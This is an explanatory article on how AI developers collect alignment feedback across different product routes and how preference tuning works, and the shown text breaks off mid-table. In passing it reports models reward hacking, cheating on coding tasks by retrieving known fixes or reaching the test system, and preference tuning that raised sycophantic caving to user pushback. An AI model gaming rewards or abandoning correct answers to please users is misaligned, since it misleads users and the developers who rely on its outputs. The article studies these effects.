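# Where AI developers get alignment feedback when they lack direct contact with users

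## Who stands between an AI developer and the people who use its model?

Alignment is the work of getting an AI model to behave as the people who make and use it intend. Much of it happens before release, but developers (the organisations that train models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) keep learning afterwards, when people bring the model their own problems. They use this feedback to train the model towards replies people prefer, to find its faults, and to catch customers who use it for prohibited purposes.

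How much feedback reaches a developer depends on who runs the product. A developer can run its own, called a first-party product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude apps and coding tool, Claude Code. A developer can also sell access through an API, a programming interface that lets another company's software send text to the model and get a reply. A company that builds a product this way is an operator, and the person who uses the product is an end user. Sometimes there is a reseller between the developer and the operator, usually a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that sells access to models other companies trained. Some developers also let customers run a model on machines the customers control, which is called self-hosting, and the traffic from a self-hosted model never reaches the developer.

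OpenAI's own documents use the word "developer" for the operator, which is confusing, since OpenAI is itself the developer in the ordinary sense.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the conversation and that the end user normally doesn't see. Operators write one to turn a general model into, say, a billing assistant. In a first-party product, the developer writes it.

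### One medical bill, four routes

Suppose a patient gets a hospital bill with a charge she doesn't recognise. She asks an AI to explain the charge and draft a letter disputing it, dislikes the letter, and presses the thumbs-down button. A month later the hospital either drops the charge or doesn't. This example has four versions. In the first, she uses the developer's own app. In the other three, she uses a billing assistant that her health insurer, as operator, offers its members.

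| Who holds… | Developer's own app | Operator's app on the API | Operator's app through a cloud reseller | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient's account | Developer | Operator (the developer's customer is the operator) | Operator (the reseller's customer is the operator) | Operator |
| the text | Developer | Operator; usually also the developer, for a limited time | Operator; for some models also the reseller | Operator |
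| the system prompt | Developer writes it | Operator writes it; the developer may add instructions | Operator writes it | Operator writes it |
| the thumbs-down | Developer | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| the outcome | Patient and hospital; the developer only if she comes back and mentions it | Patient and hospital; the operator too if it handles the claim | Same as on the API | Same as on the API |

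On the first route, the developer has the patient's account, so it can in principle connect this conversation with her earlier ones. It also controls the instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its web, desktop and mobile apps and periodically revises it to improve replies. Those revisions don't apply to the API. So if the letter comes out badly in Anthropic's own app, the company can check whether the instructions or the model caused the problem, and can change either.

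If a user rates a response, for example with a thumbs-down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation from its consumer apps for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. This protects the patient's privacy, but presumably it also means that whoever reads her complaint can't ask her what was wrong with the letter.

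On the second route, the insurer pays OpenAI for each request its app sends. The insurer writes the system prompt, perhaps telling the model to explain charges in plain words and never to advise anyone to withhold payment. OpenAI can add its own messages, which outrank the insurer's and which the insurer may not know about, according to the Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI receives the text the model has to answer, but not much of the context. The Model Spec notes that over the API, the model cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the operator, in this case the insurer, or how its output relates to what that person sees. The insurer's app might cut the letter to three lines, or show it to a human agent first. Anyone at OpenAI who read the log would have much the same difficulty.

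When the patient presses thumbs-down, the insurer's app records it in the insurer's database. OpenAI has its own thumbs-down for API customers, but it is in the Playground, a web page where an operator's staff try out prompts, and it is off by default according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The owner of an operator's account can also opt in to sharing the app's inputs and outputs with OpenAI. In return, OpenAI gives some customers free daily use of up to 1 million tokens (the word fragments by which it bills) on a group of mostly larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. The shared data would still not include the patient's rating unless the insurer found some other way to pass it on.

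But the insurer may know how the dispute ended, because it processes the claim. OpenAI probably wouldn't have learned that even if the patient had used ChatGPT. A developer with direct contact sees the conversation and the user's reaction to it, but often only someone else can see whether the advice worked.

On the third route, the insurer gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models, and its account is with AWS. AWS stores nothing for many models but keeps the prompts and replies for others. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), it normally keeps them for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the reviewing and the text doesn't go to Anthropic. Bedrock still has a setting named "provider_data_share", but it currently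 shares nothing with the provider. Other cloud providers' rules may differ.

In the fourth route, the developer receives nothing unless the operator chooses to report back. The insurer runs the model on its own processors, and the account, text, instructions and rating all stay there. Poolside, a developer of coding models, supports this arrangement. Its current software can run models on processors inside the customer's own deployment, but it can also send requests to an outside API, and an older version used Amazon Bedrock. A customer can therefore install the software on its own systems and still send every conversation elsewhere, so what a developer could learn depends on where the model itself runs.

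### What each use of feedback needs

Preference tuning means training a model to produce replies like those that people, or another AI, have judged better. In the classic method, the model writes two replies to the same prompt and a judge picks one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model to predict which reply a judge would pick, then adjusts the first model so that its replies score higher. Other methods skip the second model and train on the choices directly. Both approaches need comparisons, so a thumbs-down is hard to use because it shows that the patient rejected one letter but not which letter she would have accepted. Some training methods can use single ratings, but they get less from each one. A paid stranger can compare two letters about an invented bill, so this is the easiest of the three uses to continue without users, although the stranger may not pick the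 letter the patient would have picked.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults. A tester might give the model bills with no dates on them and check whether it makes up a legal deadline for the dispute. To reproduce a fault, the developer needs the prompt, the bad reply, and the system prompt if there was one. Real users also run into faults, often in situations no tester thought of, but they report them inconsistently. The patient may well complain that her letter sounds rude, but she is unlikely to report a made-up deadline because she has no way to tell that the model made it up. As with preference tuning, the developer can do without her name. The context is harder to do without, because a tester who has never seen the insurer's instructions may never find a fault that appears only under them.

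Misuse detection means finding customers or end users who use a model for prohibited purposes, and identity does matter for this. One letter disputing a hospital charge is innocent, but four hundred in an afternoon, each in a different patient's name, look like fraud to someone who can see that they all came from the same place. Without that information, the pattern is hidden. The developer can link requests by the user's account in its own app and by the operator's account on the API.

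OpenAI has published a procedure, introduced with GPT-5, for stopping people from getting hazardous information through an operator's product. Classifiers (automatic sorting programs) grade each request by risk. If an operator's requests repeatedly reach a high grade, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the operator's access to the model, so one person's requests can end the service for all the operator's end users. To avoid this, an operator can attach a scrambled ID to each request that stays the same for each end user and contains no personal information. OpenAI recommends these IDs but doesn't require them. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, an operator that uses Vercel's gateway to reach several models can also send an ID through it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The developer can then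 see that a series of requests came from one person, and block that person, without learning who it is. Only the operator can match the ID to a customer, and the operator is responsible for stopping a blocked customer from opening a new account.

### Four permissions

People often ask whether a company "has access to" a conversation, and the question runs together four permissions:

- to process it, meaning to run the text through the model and return a reply
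- to store it after the reply has gone out
- to let staff read it
- to train a model on it

An AI developer that processes users' conversations doesn't always store them, read them or train on them. Under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI processes an operator's requests but keeps the content out of its monitoring logs, with a few exceptions, such as images that may show child sexual abuse. Under an arrangement called "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", OpenAI stores conversations in encrypted logs that its staff may not review unless the law requires it. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days and can read them to look for abuse, but it doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in.

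Developers usually list the purposes for which their employees may read users' conversations. For ChatGPT and its other consumer services, OpenAI lists four: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix problems with the product, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last. Anthropic's employees can't open conversations from its consumer products by default, except when a user consents to share one as part of giving feedback or when the Trust & Safety team reviews one to enforce the usage policy.

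These permissions don't quite fall into a single ranking with training at the top. Training is automated, and a conversation can be included without any employee having opened it. So a patient might reasonably object to a stranger reading about her hospital stay but not to the training, or the reverse.

The three uses of feedback also need different permissions. Preference tuning on real conversations needs permission to train. Understanding a fault that a user ran into generally requires someone to read the conversation. Misuse detection can partly rely on processing alone, because a classifier can check each request as it passes through, but spotting a pattern across weeks requires storing some data. When the patient opts out of training in ChatGPT, OpenAI can no longer train on her new conversations but can still check them for abuse.

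A workplace account can limit the feedback a developer can use, even when the developer runs the app. Suppose a clerk in the hospital's billing office uses Claude under the hospital's contract. Anthropic runs the app, holds the text and receives any rating, as on the first route. But by default it doesn't train on conversations in its commercial products, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. If the clerk gives a conversation a thumbs up or down, Anthropic may train on it, but the hospital can switch the rating button off for all its staff. Different terms can apply even to the same software. Claude Code falls under Anthropic's consumer terms when someone uses it through an individual plan, and under its commercial terms when they use it through the API or a company plan.

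### Most large developers use several routes at once

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. The journalist Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company's revenue for the first half of the year came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell those models. OpenAI offers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex to individuals, separate ChatGPT plans to businesses, and an API. It also sells partly through cloud partners. Both companies belong at the high-contact end of the range because they have their own apps, but both also have customers whose end users they never meet. Poolside's self-hosted deployments belong at the low-contact end.

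Revenue is a poor guide to the share of each developer's conversations that comes through each route. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), when a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for a Claude service, Anthropic books the full $100 and records the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. The same amount of use can therefore look larger in one company's accounts than in the other's. Revenue also tracks conversations poorly because a subscriber pays the same fee for one question as for hundreds.

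A large developer that lacks direct contact with users usually lacks it for only part of its traffic, and feedback from the rest may still help. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out. If ChatGPT users keep rejecting letters that sound rude, the next model may also write politer letters for an insurer's members who use it in an app OpenAI doesn't run. But those members use the model under instructions OpenAI didn't write, and some of them may want less polite letters.

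## How do developers tune preferences without users?

Preference tuning needs prompts and judgments, and a developer can get both without having any users. When the patient's thumbs-down stays in her insurer's database, the model's developer can still pay someone to read two letters like hers and choose the better one, or have another model choose. Developers with millions of users also pay for judgments.

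### From two letters to a trained model

In the classic method, the developer collects prompts, the model writes two or more replies to each, and a judge picks the best one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the judge's choices and scores each reply. The developer then trains the first model to write replies that score well.

Training the reward model requires some way to turn scores into predicted choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons. If letters A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

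$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives a polite letter a score of 3 and a blunt one a score of 2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a judge will choose the polite letter about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction as 3 and 2.

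Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as likely as possible. If 73 judges in 100 choose the polite letter over the blunt one, the gap between the two letters' scores settles near 1. The first model then learns to write polite letters, and the 27 judges who preferred the blunt one mostly don't get what they wanted.

The model may also find replies that the reward model scores highly and no person would like, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. For each reply $y$, the training tries to raise

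$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes the reply, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the same probability for the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. It scores each reply as $\beta$ times that same logarithm, puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the model directly on the judge's choices.

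### The first prompts and judgments

Prompts and judgments needn't come from the same people. For InstructGPT (2022), which made this procedure famous, OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier models in the Playground, and left out prompts from customers' live products. About 40 contractors then ranked the replies, following OpenAI's instructions. The customers influenced which tasks the model practised, but the contractors decided what counted as a good answer.

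That same year, Anthropic hired crowdworkers to make up their own requests, chat with the model, and choose between two replies at each turn. Meta bought more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 (2023) in much the same way, with annotators writing a prompt and then picking one of two replies.

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces some of the hired judges with a model. Researchers write a list of principles in plain English. The model criticises its own reply using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewrites. Next, a model chooses which of two replies better follows the principles, and the developer trains the reward model on those choices. In the original version the AI judged only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

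The largest companies' current practices are harder to determine. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The documents mostly explain how annotators compare replies, with few details about who the annotators are or how the company chooses prompts. The paper criticises the recent documents for not disclosing how companies collect human feedback. Some developers with far fewer users publish much more detail.

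### Three developers' recipes

Cohere sells models to businesses, NVIDIA mostly sells chips, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit research institute. None has a consumer chatbot close to the size of ChatGPT. Cohere describes its data in *Command A* (2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of comparisons that NVIDIA bought and released. Ai2 explains its methods in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

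| | Prompts | Judgments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, *Command A* | Mostly written by models, on business topics | Human annotators, and reward models | For the reward model, about 4 million lower-quality samples, then about 350,000 better ones |
| NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues | Real people's, from public chat logs | More than 6,400 paid annotators | 40,476 comparisons |
| Ai2, *Tulu 3* | Reused from an earlier training stage, or new ones from the same sources | GPT-4o | Four replies per prompt |
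| Ai2, *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | Public datasets, about a fifth of it from the chat log WildChat | No judge: a large model's reply always counts as better than a small one's | 200,000 prompts |

So even developers with few users often use requests from real people, though those people wrote them to someone else's model. Cohere's recipe is the furthest from real use, at least for prompts.

### What invented prompts leave out

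For general instruction-following, Cohere has models generate requests across various fields, mostly business ones. Its model writes two replies to each request, and annotators rate both. If an annotator prefers one reply but gives it less than the top rating, they rewrite it, and the rewrite becomes another reply to compare. Cohere also generates system prompts, such as an instruction to always respond in French or to avoid certain words, and attaches them to requests. This partly makes up for not seeing operators' real instructions, though an instruction to respond in French is much simpler than what an insurer would tell its billing assistant about denied claims.

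An Ai2 experiment bears on whether real prompts are better than invented ones. It is only indirect evidence about preference tuning because it tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Ai2 trained one model on 100,000 examples, then trained others on the same set plus up to 100,000 examples from one extra source.

| Training data | Average of nine benchmarks | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Coding (HumanEval) |
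|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| Plus prompts from WildChat users and OpenAssistant volunteers | 44.2 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
| Plus invented instructions from made-up personas | 45.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 25.0 |

The invented prompts did slightly better on average, mainly because of a very large gain on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The invented prompts contain many such instructions, so the model had practised following them during training. The real prompts did better on open-ended chat, so a developer building a chatbot might reasonably prefer them despite their lower average. Both kinds of prompt made the model worse at the coding test.

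Some real prompts are worth leaving out. *Olmo 3* reports that the model behaved better after the team removed or thinned out WildChat requests unsuited to the model, such as requests for images and bare greetings.

A developer without users may also not know which kinds of requests its data lacks. NVIDIA used the HelpSteer3 comparisons to tune a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. On WildBench, a set of real-world tasks, the tuned model scored slightly above a 2024 version of GPT-4o overall (60.0 against 59.3) but clearly below it on data analysis (52.5 against 57.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that their data contained too few data analysis tasks. A developer with its own traffic could count how often people ask for data analysis, but NVIDIA could infer the gap only because WildBench tests data analysis.

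Follow-up messages are especially hard to replace. For the same dataset, NVIDIA wanted to avoid using any of ChatGPT's text, so it kept the users' messages from long conversations and had other models rewrite the replies in between. The annotators saw only the rewritten version. If a user had written "shorter, please" after a rambling reply from ChatGPT, an annotator might see that message after a reply that was already short.

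For the later *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took opening messages from WildChat and LMArena, a public site where visitors compare models, and had a language model write the rest of the user's messages. The simulated user follows strategies that people wrote in advance, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. This makes the conversations more varied, but only in ways the staff thought of. The strategies probably don't cover, for example, a patient who suddenly mentions that the hospital has already sent the bill to a debt collector.

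### Buying judgments

NVIDIA bought the HelpSteer3 judgments through two firms. Scale AI found and managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated did the same for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed work experience as software engineers. The annotators came from 77 countries and regions.

Three to five annotators compared each pair of replies, rating one as "slightly better" to "much better" than the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use a language model. NVIDIA then kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. The published agreement between annotators is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but Wang and colleagues credit that partly to this filtering, so it is weak evidence of how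 often annotators disagreed before it. The filter presumably also removed some pairs where either preference was reasonable.

The purchase seems to have worked. On Arena Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares replies to 500 difficult prompts, Llama 3.3's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 after NVIDIA tuned it with a reward model trained on the English comparisons. Tuning it with an earlier NVIDIA reward model, from a project with only 9,125 comparisons, had raised the score to 80.7. Several thousand careful comparisons may therefore be enough to produce much of the improvement, although the two reward models differed in more than their data.

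Some of the gain may come from a preference for longer replies. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which one reply was correct and the other contained a planted error. The English reward model chose the correct reply 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. Accuracy fell much less for the reward model trained on the other languages, from 84.7% to 78.3%, yet the model tuned with it scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by another team, had already reported that human annotators prefer longer replies until the repetition starts to bother them.

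The choice of annotation firm may also affect the judgments. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm judgments ("better"), whereas Translated's more often hedged ("slightly better"). Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. In the Bradley–Terry formula, firmer wording can look like a stronger preference.

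NVIDIA also shaped the judgments through its guidelines, in which it asked coding annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a conventional style. A reward model trained only on those comparisons did badly on coding benchmarks, which measure only whether the code is correct. NVIDIA defends the guidelines as closer to real programming, which seems fair, but the preference for well-commented, conventional code came at least partly from NVIDIA.

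Developers keep using a dataset like this long after it is made. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on votes by visitors to LMArena, some synthetic safety examples, and HelpSteer3. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. The replies in HelpSteer3 came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so by 2026 NVIDIA was training new models partly on people's opinions of replies from much weaker ones.

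Developers still need to buy judgments even when they have users. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025. A user can say whether she liked an explanation of her bill, but a billing specialist is more likely to notice if the explanation is wrong.

### Whose preferences?

The best evidence that the choice of annotators matters comes from an academic project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk with 21 models about subjects of their own choosing. At the start of each conversation, participants saw up to four replies from different models and rated each on a sliding scale, with no guidelines on what makes a good reply. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave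 it.

The models' rankings depended on who was judging them. Compared with the overall rankings, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, and a Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa. The subject of the conversation also mattered. The model Zephyr did well on controversial topics but worse when people could ask for anything. The result of preference tuning therefore depends on both the judges and the conversations they judge, and a developer that hires more varied judges but gives them the same office tasks has addressed only the first.

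Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. In the American sample, a panel of 100 men tended to choose models that the whole population liked less than those chosen by a representative panel of 100. A panel of 100 white people did slightly better than the representative panel for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside three others at random.

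These findings may not fully carry over to preference tuning. The participants chose among finished models from 2023, with replies capped at about 50 words. Most of the conversations were deliberately about values or controversies, and people probably disagree more about abortion than about a letter to a hospital. The participants all spoke English and worked for an online survey platform at £9 an hour. Still, 1,500 people chosen for their variety are a better guide to the range of opinion than whoever happens to work for an annotation firm, and the firm's customer usually can't tell which opinions it is missing.

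A developer's own users aren't a representative sample of humanity either. But they are the people who have to live with the product.

### Letting a model judge

AI judgments are cheaper and faster than human ones. For Tülu 3, Ai2 had various models answer each prompt and asked GPT-4o to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. Ai2 then used the better-rated replies as the preferred ones.

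NVIDIA's newer judges are generative reward models, which write out the strengths and weaknesses of two replies before scoring them. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the model being trained writes 16 replies to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the replies in a ring and makes only 16, comparing each reply with the next. The judge still relies on human judgments, since NVIDIA trained it on about 40,000 purchased comparisons, but it can now make any number of new ones.

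In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA can also give the judge written principles, much as in Constitutional AI. After each round of training, NVIDIA tests the model on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then picks data and principles to correct them, so it doesn't have to retrain the judge each time. This is a reasonable substitute for user complaints as long as the benchmarks test for the problems users would have reported.

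NVIDIA also reports that larger models get better at exploiting flaws in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller than they are. It therefore built Ultra's reward model from Ultra itself. This should make the reward model harder to exploit, but it might also share some of Ultra's blind spots.

AI judges have biases from their own training. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 favours its own replies and those of models trained to write like it. They add that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data that GPT-4 has judged, so a developer may be unable to use even good judgments.

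The models that write the replies can also pass on habits, and the evidence for this is stronger. For half of the preference pairs in one version of Olmo 3, Ai2 used no judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred reply to each prompt, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply. The idea is that a model can learn from the contrast between good and bad replies even when imitating the good ones no longer helps. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 found that imitating more of Qwen3-32B's output made the model worse, while training on the contrast improved it on a wide range of benchmarks.

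In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues found that preference tuning can, as a side effect, make a model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then pushed back with messages such as "That's wrong!" and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model gave in 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% of the time afterwards.

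Nothing in the data looked responsible, since only 4% of the examples were conversations of more than one turn and the researchers found none in which a model caved in to a user who was wrong. But the two models that wrote the replies differed. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, perhaps partly because larger models tend to be more sycophantic. If one model writes every preferred reply and another writes every rejected one, the score that best explains the "judgments" is how much more likely a reply is to come from the first model than the second. DPO trains towards that score, and so towards anything that distinguishes the first model from the second, including habits that aren't visible in the examples.

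The researchers tested this by swapping the labels. When trained on these pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time if Qwen3-32B's replies were preferred and 0.6% of the time if Qwen3-0.6B's were. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the rates at which the two models that wrote the replies gave in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples hardly helped.

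Having a judge choose among replies from many models was safer. Training only on the half of the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, with replies from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half the increase in sycophancy. In Tülu 3, which also used a judge and a pool of models, preference tuning slightly reduced sycophancy. These results are a good reason to use a variety of models to write replies. Blank and colleagues still expect some sycophancy to get through, because the models that write the best replies often give in to users.

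When NVIDIA audited the synthetic training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, it found that some of the teacher models occasionally promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed replies containing phrases such as "our nation" or "our party". This kind of filter works when specific phrases identify the unwanted behavior, but no such phrases identified the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data.

### Rewards a program can check

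Developers sometimes don't need a judge because a program can check the answer, as is common in mathematics and coding. Cohere's reward for code is the share of tests the code passes, so code that passes a fifth of them gets 0.2. A reply with no valid code gets −1.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* lists roughly 350,000 tasks for this kind of training, including about 121,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in competitive programming and 135,000 multiple-choice questions. A model still grades about 15,000 of them. About 1,000 tasks simulate a bank's customer service, where the model being trained might have to unblock a card or settle a dispute over an account. A program then checks whether the bank's database ends up with the right contents. A developer could build the same kind of simulation for hospital bills without any contact with patients.

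Firms now sell tasks as well as judgments. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used office assignments from the company AfterQuery. Each assignment gives the model reference files and asks it to produce something like a spreadsheet or a report. Ultra's score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, rose from 28.9 to 46.7 after the training stages that used these assignments.

Checks can be too narrow. In one set of 9,000 tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano, the model has to summarise a document in a fixed data format, and it gets the full reward if the format is right, whatever the summary says. Models can also cheat. In Ultra's coding tasks, the project's later history sometimes contained the correct fix, so NVIDIA deleted that history and blocked the commands that could fetch it again. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward that includes penalties. The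 reward is normally the share of the required criteria the model meets, but the model gets −0.25 for trying to reach the system that runs the test, and zero if it causes a side effect nobody asked for, even if it meets every criterion.

Cohere's experience suggests that developers still need people more for coding than for mathematics. In mathematics, artificial examples worked better than human-written ones. In coding, inventing new problems helped small models but made almost no difference to large ones, which needed human annotation and variations on existing data. Cohere also asked annotators about the style and structure of code and the quality of explanations, to avoid fitting its model to an AI judge's preferences.

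A program could check that the amount and date in the patient's letter match the bill and that the letter fits on a page, but not whether it sounds like something she would be willing to sign.

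## What do real users' reactions add to preference tuning?

The patient is the best judge of whether a letter sounds like something she would sign. If she uses the developer's own app, she may rate the letter, which is explicit feedback. She may also ask for a firmer tone, rewrite a paragraph, or give up and phone the hospital. These reactions are implicit feedback, because she isn't trying to rate the letter.

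| What the patient does | How a developer can train on it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs up or down | Train a reward model to predict the rating | She never saw a second letter, so there is no comparison |
| Picks one of two letters side by side | Use the choice directly as a comparison | She may pick one at random to get past the question |
| Asks for a new version and rates it as better or worse | Compare the two versions | Most people never rate the second version |
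| Edits the letter | Prefer her version to the model's | The developer sees the edit only if she makes it in the app |
| Rephrases the request or complains | Count the first letter as rejected and have a model write a better one | She may simply have thought of something new |
| Leaves | Count it as a weak sign of success or failure | Satisfied people leave too |

People who use the feedback buttons are probably not typical users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*, mostly people who had given feedback. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer, and 29% had written a comment. Over three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had already used AI or data science tools in some depth. The sample doesn't represent all ChatGPT users, but people in it with this technical experience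 were more likely to write comments. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive.

Explicit feedback can still be valuable. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other comparisons, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

### Training on hearts

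The most informative public experiment on explicit feedback comes from Meta. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and do so for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. That is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back.

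The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, which Meta had trained on annotators' judgments. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

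| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.7% | – |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

The training worked as Meta intended, but users often give a heart as they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which would hurt a patient who had forgotten to mention her insurance.

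The reward model also sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Hearts did help Meta forecast how users would react to a new version of the chatbot, which annotators couldn't easily do. The team had the reward model score replies from ten earlier versions, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. A developer could use this forecast to stop a bad update before release, as long as hearts measure what the developer cares about. Han and colleagues warn that on its own the score mostly captures a positive tone.

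The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Users of other products may want a more serious tone. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their messages. Of these users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. Tuning a model on heart reactions might therefore make it worse for most people who want help with a hospital bill.

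### How often do users complain?

Follow-up messages are far more common than heart reactions. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat. It classed 83% of the messages after the fifth turn as "re-attempts with feedback", meaning the user was still pursuing the same task and had indicated what to change.

The 83% figure is correct but doesn't describe typical conversations. The average WildChat conversation has only 2.54 turns, so few reach a sixth, and those that do probably come disproportionately from people who haven't got what they want. Across all conversations, re-attempts with feedback make up 26.5% of user messages, or about 36% excluding first messages.

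The category is also broad. GPT-4o saw two of the user's requests but not the reply in between, and was told to count any revised prompt as feedback. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it, which could easily be an ordinary next question. In another dataset drawn from WildChat, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in only 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%.

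Models aren't very reliable at this sorting. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

### Do complaints make better training data?

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model improves if it learns from what users complained about. They took conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from the site now called LMArena, in which the user had expressed dissatisfaction. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new answer to the original request, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. Finally, they trained two small, older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. The results for WildChat were:

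| What the small model imitated | MTBench (Vicuna / Mistral) | WildBench (Vicuna / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
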